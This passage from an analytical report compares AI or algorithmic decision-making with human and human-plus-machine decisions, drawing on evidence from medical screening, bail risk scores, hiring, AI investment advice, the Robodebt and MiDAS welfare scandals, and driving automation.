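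*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) provides the latest results, which cover interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. The table combines these results with detection rates from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

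| Result | Software and radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with the software found more cancers without increasing the rate of false alarms. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, from two readings per scan to an average of about 1.12.

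The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The rates correspond to about 82 cases with the software and 93 without it, a fall of 12%. With so few cases, the true effect could range from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 18%. The trial was designed to show that the software did not make the rate much worse, and it did show that.

Screening with the software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Some of the other additional cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The position paper argues that most of the gain is real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that women in the software group were also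 less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years. This is better evidence of benefit than the number of cancers found, since finding harmless tumours would not reduce the number of dangerous ones.

MASAI shows that a well-designed pair can outperform two people. It can't show whether the software would have done even better alone, because at least one radiologist read every scan. It also doesn't separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of marking suspicious areas. Researchers could compare the software's recorded scores with later diagnoses, but if the software flagged a suspected cancer and the radiologist dismissed it, nobody did a biopsy to check.

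A different Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing a program on its own. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and a program read the same scans from 55,581 women, without showing the radiologists the program's result. At this first reading, the program alone flagged about as many of the cancers that screening confirmed as the two radiologists did together (246 versus 250). But radiologists still discussed the flagged scans and decided which women to recall, so the study does not show how many healthy women the program would have recalled by itself.

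### Systems that act without a clinician

Regulators have cleared a few medical systems to make decisions on their own. The oldest well-known example screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the system, then called IDx-DR, in 2018 for patients aged 22 or over with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff at a general practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year.

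Before authorisation, the maker had to test the system against two targets fixed in advance: detecting more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease and clearing more than 82.5% of the others. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) reported the trial, in which 819 patients had usable results. The system detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, missing 25, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, referring 65 unnecessarily. The maker accepts liability for the software's diagnoses when clinics use it as authorised.

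This kind of system has also been tested without a clinician in a randomised trial. Wolf and colleagues (2024) assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an immediate test by the software or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the second. The trial measured attendance, not accuracy, but specialists cannot detect disease in patients they never see. Among 100 patients with a disease, software that tested everyone and detected 87% of cases would find 87, while a perfect specialist who saw 22% of the patients would find 22. Removing the clinician can therefore reduce harm even if the clinician is more accurate.

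Chest X-ray software handles a narrower share of cases. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report X-rays that it classes as normal with high confidence. It sends all others to a radiologist, an example of case-splitting. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial tool of this kind on 1,529 past X-rays from Danish hospitals. It cleared 130, of which 10 were abnormal. One of those 10 was among the sample's 617 critical X-rays.

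That is a low error rate, but the software took over less than 9% of the work, and 72% of the X-rays in the sample showed some abnormality. It could clear a larger share in a clinic where most patients are healthy. Product-liability law and national rules on negligence by hospitals and doctors determine who must compensate a patient after a missed finding; European certification does not.

Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals, which began in January 2026, has weaker evidence. Patients use a system from the company Doctronic to get 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists 192 permitted drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program*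 (2026), the scheme excludes high-risk drugs, and the software checks the patient's identity and looks for reasons not to renew before approving a request. The software passes uncertain cases to clinicians, and physicians review its output for the first 250 patients.

A company study from July 2025, described by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), impressed state officials. In it, Doctronic's software reached the same diagnosis as a clinician in four out of five urgent-care consultations and chose a compatible treatment in 99%. But an urgent-care patient with a sore throat has a new problem to diagnose, whereas the main danger in a renewal is that something has changed since the last prescription, such as the patient's kidney function.

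The software may lack information about such a change. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the scheme should require access to the patient's existing health record. The memorandum defends the scheme by comparing the software with how American clinicians renew prescriptions in practice, since they may also lack a full record. This is the right comparison for deciding whether the scheme adds risk, but it does not measure how many harmful renewals the software or the clinicians approve.

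Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, the software would recommend 720 renewals in every 1,000 requests, and physicians would dispute about 65 of them. Without physician review, those 65 patients would have received a drug that a physician thought they should not have, or not without further questions.

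The 65 disagreements don't show how often the software was wrong. The physicians may have been too cautious in some of those cases, and may have approved harmful renewals among the other 655 because they were reviewing the software's answer instead of reaching their own. They also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review. To learn whether the physicians add anything, the review would need outside clinicians to judge the disputed renewals and a sample of the undisputed ones, without knowing who had recommended what.

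When Utah published these results in May, physicians were still reviewing the recommendations, so the scheme had not yet shown how the software performs alone. Clinicians responsible for medical licensing in the state say the scheme blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026).

Liability is also less clear than for the eye test. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* explains that Utah has agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic if the company keeps to a contract that includes safety and privacy protections. The agreement protects the company from one kind of action by the state but does not establish whom an injured patient can sue.

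### A risk score in a Wisconsin courtroom

The main counterexample to the claim that machines do better alone comes from a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score used in dozens of American jurisdictions, is meant to help the judge decide. It uses age and eight facts about criminal history to estimate the risk that a person will miss a court date, commit a new offence or commit a violent one. A local formula turns these estimates into a recommendation of release or cash bail.

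The trial randomly assigned whether the judge saw the score in each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers had the score's recommendation for every case, including those where the judge did not see it.

| Judge's decision | Score's recommendation | Cases, judge without score | Cases, judge with score |
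|---|---|---:|---:|
| Release | Release | 510 | 543 |
| Release | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Release | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

The score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%, whether or not the judge saw the score. When the judge did see it, agreement with the score rose from 70% to 75.5%.

To find out who was right, the researchers had to know how each person would behave if released, but they could observe this only for people the judge released. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it also arises in breast screening when a patient doesn't have a biopsy.

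Random assignment partly solves the problem of not knowing whether people the judge didn't release would have offended. Suppose the judge sees the score for one group of 1,000 people but not for another, and that 620 people are released and commit no offence in the first group, compared with 600 in the second. Because chance formed the groups, they should contain about the same number of people who would commit no offence if released, even though nobody knows that number. The 20 additional harmless people released with the score therefore mean that about 20 fewer faced needless bail. Researchers can count offences by released people directly, so they can estimate how the score changed both needless bail and the release of people who go on to offend.

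Estimating what the score would have done alone is harder, because the score never decided a case by itself. In most cases this does not matter. Where the judge and the score agreed, replacing the judge would change nothing. Where the judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail, the researchers could see whether the person then offended. The only unknown outcomes that affect the comparison are those of people whom the judge gave cash bail but the score would have released. They account for 89 of the 943 cases without the score.

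For the unknown cases, the method considers every possibility, from the score being right about all of them to it being wrong about all of them. Suppose that 10 of the 195 people in the second row were arrested for a violent offence after release. The score would have been right about those 10 and wrong about the other 185, making 175 more errors than the judge. With the 89 unknown cases included, the score would still have done worse than the judge, making 86 more errors if it was right about all of them and 264 more if it was wrong about all of them.

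Now suppose that any new offence counts, and 60 of the 195 committed one. The score would then have made between 14 fewer errors and 164 more, so the data could not show which was better. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range with more information, including the results from the other group, but the basic reasoning is the same.

The judge's error rate did not change significantly when the score was available. Following the score alone would have led to significantly more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. The difference was especially large for non-white defendants, although race is not an input to the score. The score alone showed no clear advantage in avoiding releases that led to offences or missed court dates. For violent offences, its total error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's.

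If a needless bail order is as bad as a harmful release, the judge was better than the score at predicting violent offences, but the comparison is uncertain for missed court dates. The judge is better on violent offences if a needless bail order counts at least 0.35 times as much as a violent offence, and clearly better on missed court dates if it counts at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly favoured the score.

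They also asked Llama 3, an openly available language model, to decide from the same facts used to calculate the score. It too would have imposed much more needless bail than the judge. Splitting the cases, by showing the judge the score only for some combinations of high risk, would have reduced the judge's error rate by only about one percentage point.

In this court, judges alone and judges who saw the score did about equally well, and the score alone did worse. Banning the pairing would therefore change little if judges went back to deciding unaided, and would increase errors if the county replaced them with the score. Research that favours machines on images or written cases does not justify removing the judge here.

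The result has limits. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes it as one judge's record, and another judge might be harsher or less accurate. The data cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. The score is a simple formula, and Llama 3 is an old model that was not trained on the county's cases. The judge could also learn facts at the hearing that neither system had.

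The county's cut-off for recommending bail also matters, since a more lenient one would have led to less needless bail but more harmful releases. The trial is stronger evidence against this recommendation rule than against the predictions behind it or algorithms in general. But an agency that adopts a machine also adopts a cut-off, and a bad cut-off harms people too.

### The same score in Utah

A second trial of the score shows how much the local setting matters. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges were harsher than the score. In 52.7% of cases decided without the score, judges demanded cash bail when the score would have recommended release. With the score, this fell to 46.1%, and the share of people released without bail rose from about 18% to 24%.

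Utah's judges decided from a file without a hearing, so the researchers could obtain everything the judges had seen, including the police officer's description of the arrest. The researchers assume that people with similar files would have behaved similarly under the same decision, whichever decision they actually received. This lets them estimate the missing outcomes instead of working with a range, but the estimates are reliable only if the assumption holds.

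Imai and colleagues also question the definition of a correct decision used in Dane County, where cash bail counted as correct if the person would have offended on release. Some people offend whether or not they face cash bail, and for others bail may itself make an offence more likely, so demanding it prevents nothing. Imai and colleagues therefore consider what would happen under each decision and let the user choose how much weight to give the harm of cash bail, of offences and of regret over a needless order. The more weight the user gives to the harm of cash bail, the more often judges with the score do better than judges without it. With other weights, judges do better without the score, or the data do not show which group does better.

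### Narrow tasks and contested judgments

Breast screening suits software because the question is narrow and a biopsy or later diagnosis eventually answers it in most cases. These answers help engineers train the software and researchers check it. Diabetic eye tests have similar advantages, and their users can send patients with unclear results to a specialist at little cost.

Bail is different because a judge must predict behaviour, estimate how bail would change it, and decide how much liberty is worth compared with safety. An arrest is also an imperfect sign of an offence, since it depends partly on where the police look. Any finding that the machine makes more or fewer errors therefore depends on choices about all of these matters.

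Prescription renewal is a narrow task, with a short list of drugs and few possible answers for the software, but it is not easy to check. The available results measure the software's agreement with a doctor, not what happened to the patient. A bad renewal may cause harm months later, and a bad refusal may cause harm that no one traces back to it.

When a task is hard to check, people's mistakes may go unnoticed, so the difficulty doesn't prove that people do it better. In Dane County, the judge's errors were as hard to see as the score's until someone ran a trial. Even when a task is easy to check, software may still need a person alongside it. Sweden's trial supports using one radiologist instead of two on most scans. To decide whether to remove the remaining radiologist from low-risk scans, a health service would need a further comparison in which no radiologist reads them.

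## Administrative records: bail, hiring, investment and welfare decisions

Courts, employers and benefits agencies record far more decisions than any experiment could cover. If the records include the software's recommendations, researchers can see when staff followed them and when they overrode them. The records cover staff doing their ordinary jobs over months or years, but staff did not choose at random which recommendations to override.

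### Why half the outcomes are missing

The simplest way to use these records is to compare outcomes where people followed the machine with outcomes where they did not, but this can mislead. Suppose 10% of the housing payments that software recommended went to people who did not qualify, compared with 30% of the payments that officials made against its advice. The overrides still improved accuracy, because the software would have refused all of those claimants and 70% of them qualified. The error rate was higher for overrides because officials made them in doubtful cases, where anyone would make more errors.

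The agency can do this calculation only because it paid the money and checked later. If an official refuses a claim that the software would have paid, usually nobody finds out whether the family qualified. The Dane County trial had the same selective-labels problem. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes it in lending, where a bank never learns that someone it refused would have repaid. The records therefore show mistaken releases, hires and loans, but not mistaken detentions and refusals.

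Researchers often get round this using the court rota. If defendants come before whichever judge is on duty, strict and lenient judges hear similar cases. Suppose each hears 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss a court date, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 do. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and simulate jailing the ten that an algorithm rates riskiest. They know how the other 80 behaved because the judge released them all. If six of the ten missed court, then 12 of the other 80 did, which is three fewer than under the strict judge at the same release rate.

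Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this reasoning to New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. In their simulations, an algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. The paper calls these missed dates "crime" and focuses on them because New York law told judges to consider only that risk. The gains extended to other offences, including violent ones, and racial disparities could fall at the same time.

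The method can show what happens when an algorithm jails people whom a lenient judge released, but not what happens when it releases people whom every judge would jail. For the second group, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that defendants with similar records would behave similarly. The simulation also lets the algorithm make the final decision, which no court in New York had tried. The study therefore compares judges with a machine alone and does not test what judges would do with the machine's advice.

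### Judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. Each judge saw a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. The judges jailed 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have jailed. Overall, they overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases.

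A judge may override a risk score because they rank defendants differently or because they want to release more or fewer of them. To separate the two reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. This required an estimate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again before the case ends) that included defendants who were never released. Among defendants below a given risk score, some judges released nearly everyone and others fewer. The researchers drew a line through the judges' misconduct rates and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the rate for the whole group.

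On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than a random draw, with a standard error of 14 points. The version that Angelova and colleagues published in 2025 keeps the 90% and 10% figures.

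The claim about random draws rests on comparing misconduct rates among the defendants judges released and those they jailed. The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% misbehaved, or about 13.2 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants. The extrapolation suggests that releasing everyone would have produced 14.7 cases. The 17 defendants in jail would have added only 1.5 cases, a rate of 9%, well below the rate among those released. If that is right, the judges were jailing the wrong people. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and at the top of its confidence interval the jailed defendants would have misbehaved at a rate of about 20%, higher than the released ones.

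The finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm is more robust. Without any assumption about jailed defendants, the raw records are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse. When Angelova and colleagues extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possibility among the remaining defendants, the share was still at least 87%.

This result is compatible with the Dane County trial, where the score alone did worse than the judge, because the two studies tested different things. In Dane County the score recommended cash bail more often than the judge required it, and much of its disadvantage came from unnecessary bail. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the score ranked defendants. A score can rank defendants better than most judges do, yet using it can still jail too many of them at the cut-off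 a county has chosen.

The conditions also gave these judges little chance to do well. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The better judges overrode the score about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, none of which the algorithm used, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk people after a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

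Letting only the best judges override would be difficult, because the estimate for any single judge was usually too imprecise to show whether he or she belonged to the better group. Skill was at least partly stable, since performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second (the correlation was 0.64). Experience, politics and legal training gave no clear guide to which judges were better, though former police officers were less likely to be among them.

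People add little to a machine's predictions when they have only the same information. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) compared COMPAS, a commercial risk score, with members of the public who judged 1,000 defendants from short descriptions. Both predictions were correct for 49% of the defendants, only COMPAS's for about 16.2% and only the public's for about 15.9%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 81% of the time, compared with about 65% for either alone. But the files gave little indication of which to believe. In the disputed cases, the best combined model ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

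Even the public doing as well as the score may have been unusual. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) found the same result in similar conditions, but algorithms beat people in three other data sets. The gap was wider when participants did not learn the right answer after each prediction, and judges mostly do not learn it either.

### When an override is not a mistake

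All of these comparisons assume that the person shares the goal the machine was designed to serve. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines a case where the goals differed. In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for non-violent offenders, to keep low-risk people out of prison. The paper compares defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were nearly identical but received different recommendations. Those just below it, who were recommended for diversion, were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

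The score influenced the judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion. The courts locked up as many non-violent offenders as before, and reoffending did not reliably fall. Age explains much of this. Young people are the most likely to reoffend, so the score treated youth as a major risk factor, while judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. With the score in use, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

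Sentencing law allows judges to be lenient with a 19-year-old they consider less blameworthy, but a measure based on reoffending counts each lenient sentence as an error. Stevenson and Doleac argue that Kleinberg's team may have counted such choices as bad predictions and so overstated what an algorithm could gain. The objection is stronger for any agency whose staff must weigh something the software does not measure. It is weaker in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where the law let bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct and the results were similar across ages, races and kinds of offence. In the 2024 version of Stevenson and Doleac's paper, simulated strict adherence to the algorithm would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences, and counting errors cannot settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

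Judges also respond to the prospect of blame. Albright, an economist, compared Kentucky bail cases with and without an algorithmic recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases, and she suggests that judges felt safer releasing someone when an algorithm had advised it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to jail high-risk defendants before the vote, then returned to their usual habits soon after. Pretrial misconduct barely changed. Override rates may therefore depend as much on who would be blamed for a mistake as on whether the judge or the algorithm was right.

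### Managers who hire against the test

Employers have the same problem of missing outcomes, since nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whom they liked. The firms adopted it at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare locations before and after its introduction. An earlier version of the paper, covering 131 locations, found that people hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* explains that longer stays matter in jobs that take several weeks of training.

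Hoffman and colleagues then counted how often each manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more of these exceptions had hires who left sooner. If they had made the exceptions because of something they learned in interviews, their hires should have stayed at least as long as those of managers who followed the test. The comparison uses only people who were hired, so it does not require knowing how the other applicants would have done.

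The comparison is still observational. If a workplace is unpleasant, green applicants may turn down its offers and its staff may leave early, so the manager will seem to have made bad exceptions. Managers may also care about things other than how long people stay. The researchers' further check helps with the first concern, because green applicants who were passed over and hired later still stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them.

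In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a recruiter or with an AI voice agent. Recruiters made the hiring decision in both groups. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 17% higher retention after a month. This shows that a firm can gain from automating one stage of hiring and leaving the choice to people, which fits the laboratory finding that pairs do better when they divide the work. The experiment does not show whether the recruiters' final say helped, because no group had a machine making the hiring decision.

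### Investors who steer an AI adviser

Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* summarises a May 2026 study by Austin Moss, Jacqueline Wegner and Sarah Zechman of retail investors who built share portfolios by chatting with an AI adviser. The data come from one American firm between February and June 2024 and include 3,141 conversations and 4,535 recommended portfolios, of which investors bought about 10%. The firm also kept records of the rejected portfolios, and share prices are public, so the researchers could follow the rejected portfolios as well as the purchased ones. This largely removes the selective-labels problem.

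They judged each portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, the return above that of a safe asset divided by how much the return fluctuates. A portfolio that earns 6% more than a safe asset has a ratio of 0.5 if its fluctuations are 12%, and 0.4 if they are 15%. After two quarters, the ratio was 2.1% lower for each additional message the investor had sent, and 9.5% lower if the investor had named a particular share. The last portfolio in a long conversation did worse than the first, and portfolios that investors bought did worse than those they ignored. In each case the reason was higher risk, not lower returns.

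These results don't show that the messages caused the damage, because nobody assigned investors at random to talk more or less. Someone who enjoys risk may both write more and ask for riskier shares. Comparing the first and last portfolios in the same conversation removes fixed differences between investors, but people keep talking when the first answer does not suit them, perhaps because they wanted more risk than it offered. Someone with most of their savings in an index fund might sensibly use the tool to pick a few speculative shares. All the portfolios also date from the same five months, so a poor spell for the kinds of shares that talkative investors liked would affect thousands of portfolios at once. A firm could test whether the messages cause the damage by randomly limiting some customers to the first recommendation. The AI was a 2024 version of ChatGPT, and a newer one might resist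 bad requests better or comply with them more skilfully.

Professional advisers seem to do less harm. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment at a European savings bank in which a banker had the final say over AI investment advice. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely to follow it. If the advice is good, a person can therefore increase its benefit without making it more accurate, because more customers act on it.

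### Robodebt

The studies so far concern people who may make good recommendations worse. Two welfare systems show what can happen when the recommendation is bad and hardly anyone checks it.

Australia's scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office held only annual figures or totals for a period of employment. The software divided these totals evenly across fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person could not explain the difference, the government demanded repayment.

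Suppose a claimant earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income for the other 13 fortnights, when she was on benefits. The software averaged her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, and so wrongly treated her as having concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. To clear herself, she had to find payslips that might be several years old.

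Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year and could ask employers for the payslips. The scheme shifted the work of gathering evidence from officers to the people accused, and by late 2016 the government was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated for one claimant, Deanna Amato, by averaging her income was invalid. When the same court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

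Nobody knows the scheme's factual error rate. Some people did owe money, but the software never had the fortnightly figures needed to calculate how much. Every debt that relied on averaging alone lacked a legal basis, even if the claimant had been overpaid.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports with employers' records to find discrepancies. Like Robodebt, it could spread a quarter's earnings evenly across the weeks and treat the average as undeclared income. It sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and gave them ten days to reply. If they didn't reply, or ticked the wrong box, it issued a finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum, plus interest, and the agency could take it from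 wages and tax refunds.

Until August 2015 MiDAS could do all this without a member of staff looking at the case. Robert Charette's account in *IEEE Spectrum* (2018) gives the results of the state's own review:

| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* that claimants could sue agency officials for denying them a fair process. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that they could also seek damages from the state. The state agreed that autumn to pay $20 million.

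### Would a caseworker have caught the errors?

In the table, findings with some staff involvement were wrong about half as often as those with none, which suggests that people helped. But the agency did not assign cases at random, and staff may have received those with better evidence. Even if staff caused the whole difference, they still approved nearly 10,000 false accusations of fraud.

What a caseworker is allowed to do matters more than whether one is present. A Robodebt officer who rang the employer and got the payslips would have cleared the claimant in the example within a day, while an officer told to accept the average would have confirmed the debt. Both kinds of officer existed. In the scheme's first stage, staff still handled the files, and they applied averaging when a claimant did not respond. The rule was wrong before the software applied it, and some officials in Canberra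 had legal advice to that effect by the end of 2014. Adding a nominal reviewer to each debt would have raised costs and changed little else.

Caseworkers can catch a system's errors when they have their own information and the authority to act on it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect see a risk score for each family, and a technical fault made some of these scores wrong for a time. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's history. Robodebt was designed to operate without this kind of information.

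### One fault, every case

The bail and hiring studies suggest that overrides often lower average accuracy slightly. The welfare scandals are rarer but much larger. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and its officials' overrides add two errors per 100 claims, or 2,000 a year. Removing the officials eliminates those errors, but if a fault then harms 20% of claimants each year for four years, about as long as Robodebt lasted, it causes 80,000 errors. Automation therefore causes fewer errors overall only if such a fault occurs less than once in 40 years.

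How long a fault lasts matters as much as how often it occurs. If someone stopped the same fault after a month, it would cause about 1,700 errors, and automation would be the better option as long as such faults occurred less than once every ten months. In Australia, early warnings had no effect. Members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal to the level where rulings became public, so it lost individual cases and kept applying the method to everyone else. A test case in the Federal Court, with lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid, finally stopped it.

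The calculation is too favorable to the officials in one respect, because it assumes that they would have blocked the fault. At the rates in Michigan's table, a pair would have let through about half of the errors that the machine made alone, and would still have added 2,000 of its own a year in normal times.

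## Road traffic: partly automated cars, driverless cars and proposals to skip a level

Some car companies have refused to build a human-machine pair, or said they would refuse, because they expected the person in it to fail. Few agencies or hospitals have done the same. The case for avoiding semi-autonomous systems is most developed in driving, where it concerns Level 2, in which the driver must supervise the car constantly, and Level 3, in which the driver may look away but must take over on request.

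### Google, Ford and Volvo

In autumn 2012 Google lent cars that could drive themselves on motorways to some of its employees, who had promised to watch the road the whole time. Google's monthly report on the project for October 2015 describes one employee who, at 65 miles an hour, turned round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. John Krafcik, who by 2017 ran the project, renamed Waymo, told Reuters that cameras had also caught people napping and putting on make-up. He said they found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. Google gave up driver-supervised automation and worked on a car that needed no driver. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

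Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing fleets by 2021, and its executives talked about skipping Level 3. Bloomberg reported in February 2017 that engineers supervising Ford's test cars had been nodding off, despite alarms, vibrating seats and a second engineer to watch the first. Ford missed its target, and in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing their driverless system. By then Ford was selling BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system. In January 2026 it announced a Level 3 system for 2028.

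Volvo also called Level 3 unsafe in 2016, because it relies on the driver as a backup. The company planned to lend families in Gothenburg 100 cars that needed no supervision, but the first families received cars they had to supervise. Volvo later planned a system for unsupervised motorway driving, but customers still could not use one in 2025, when the company dropped the laser sensor intended for it. Volvo sold Level 2 systems throughout this period.

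These companies saw trained or well-informed people stop paying attention, but they ran no controlled comparison with ordinary driving, in which people also use phones and fall asleep. Only Google carried out the plan to skip a level, and it could pay for more than a decade of development without selling a car. A company that needs revenue from cars in the meantime will find this much harder.

### The case against relying on the driver

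The main problem at Level 2 is attention. Mütze (2024) sets out the argument in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, written for the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads. Because a driver is supervising a Level 2 system, regulators accept that it will miss some hazards. But people are bad at supervising machines for long periods, so regulators also require a camera to check that the driver is looking at the road, though it cannot detect whether the driver is thinking about it.

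Mütze cites research by Dunn and colleagues in which drivers who were used to such systems were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually. He also cites two American crash investigations. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane while the driver was probably playing a game on his phone. In Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, a driver relying on Autopilot did not react to a lorry crossing the road.

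Another study argued that Tesla drivers stayed alert because Autopilot failed often enough to keep them busy. Mütze replies that safe use would then depend on a system that regularly endangers people, while a nearly perfect system would make drivers careless. This problem is real, but improving the system can still reduce crashes. If it makes a tenth as many dangerous errors, crashes would increase only if drivers became more than ten times as likely to miss each one.

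At Level 3 the driver is allowed to stop watching the road, so the danger arises when the car hands back control. Urgent Communications' *Vehicle-human handover at Level 3 still an unsolved challenge* lists situations described by Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, in which a driver may have only seconds to take over. In one, the car in front changes lane and reveals an obstacle. Drivers in the takeover experiments responded in 2.72 seconds on average, but Sergio Savaresi, a control engineer interviewed by Seymour (2022) in *L3 ALKS*, says drivers need about ten seconds to regain control properly. In ten seconds a car travels 167 metres at 60 kilometres an hour and 361 metres at 130.

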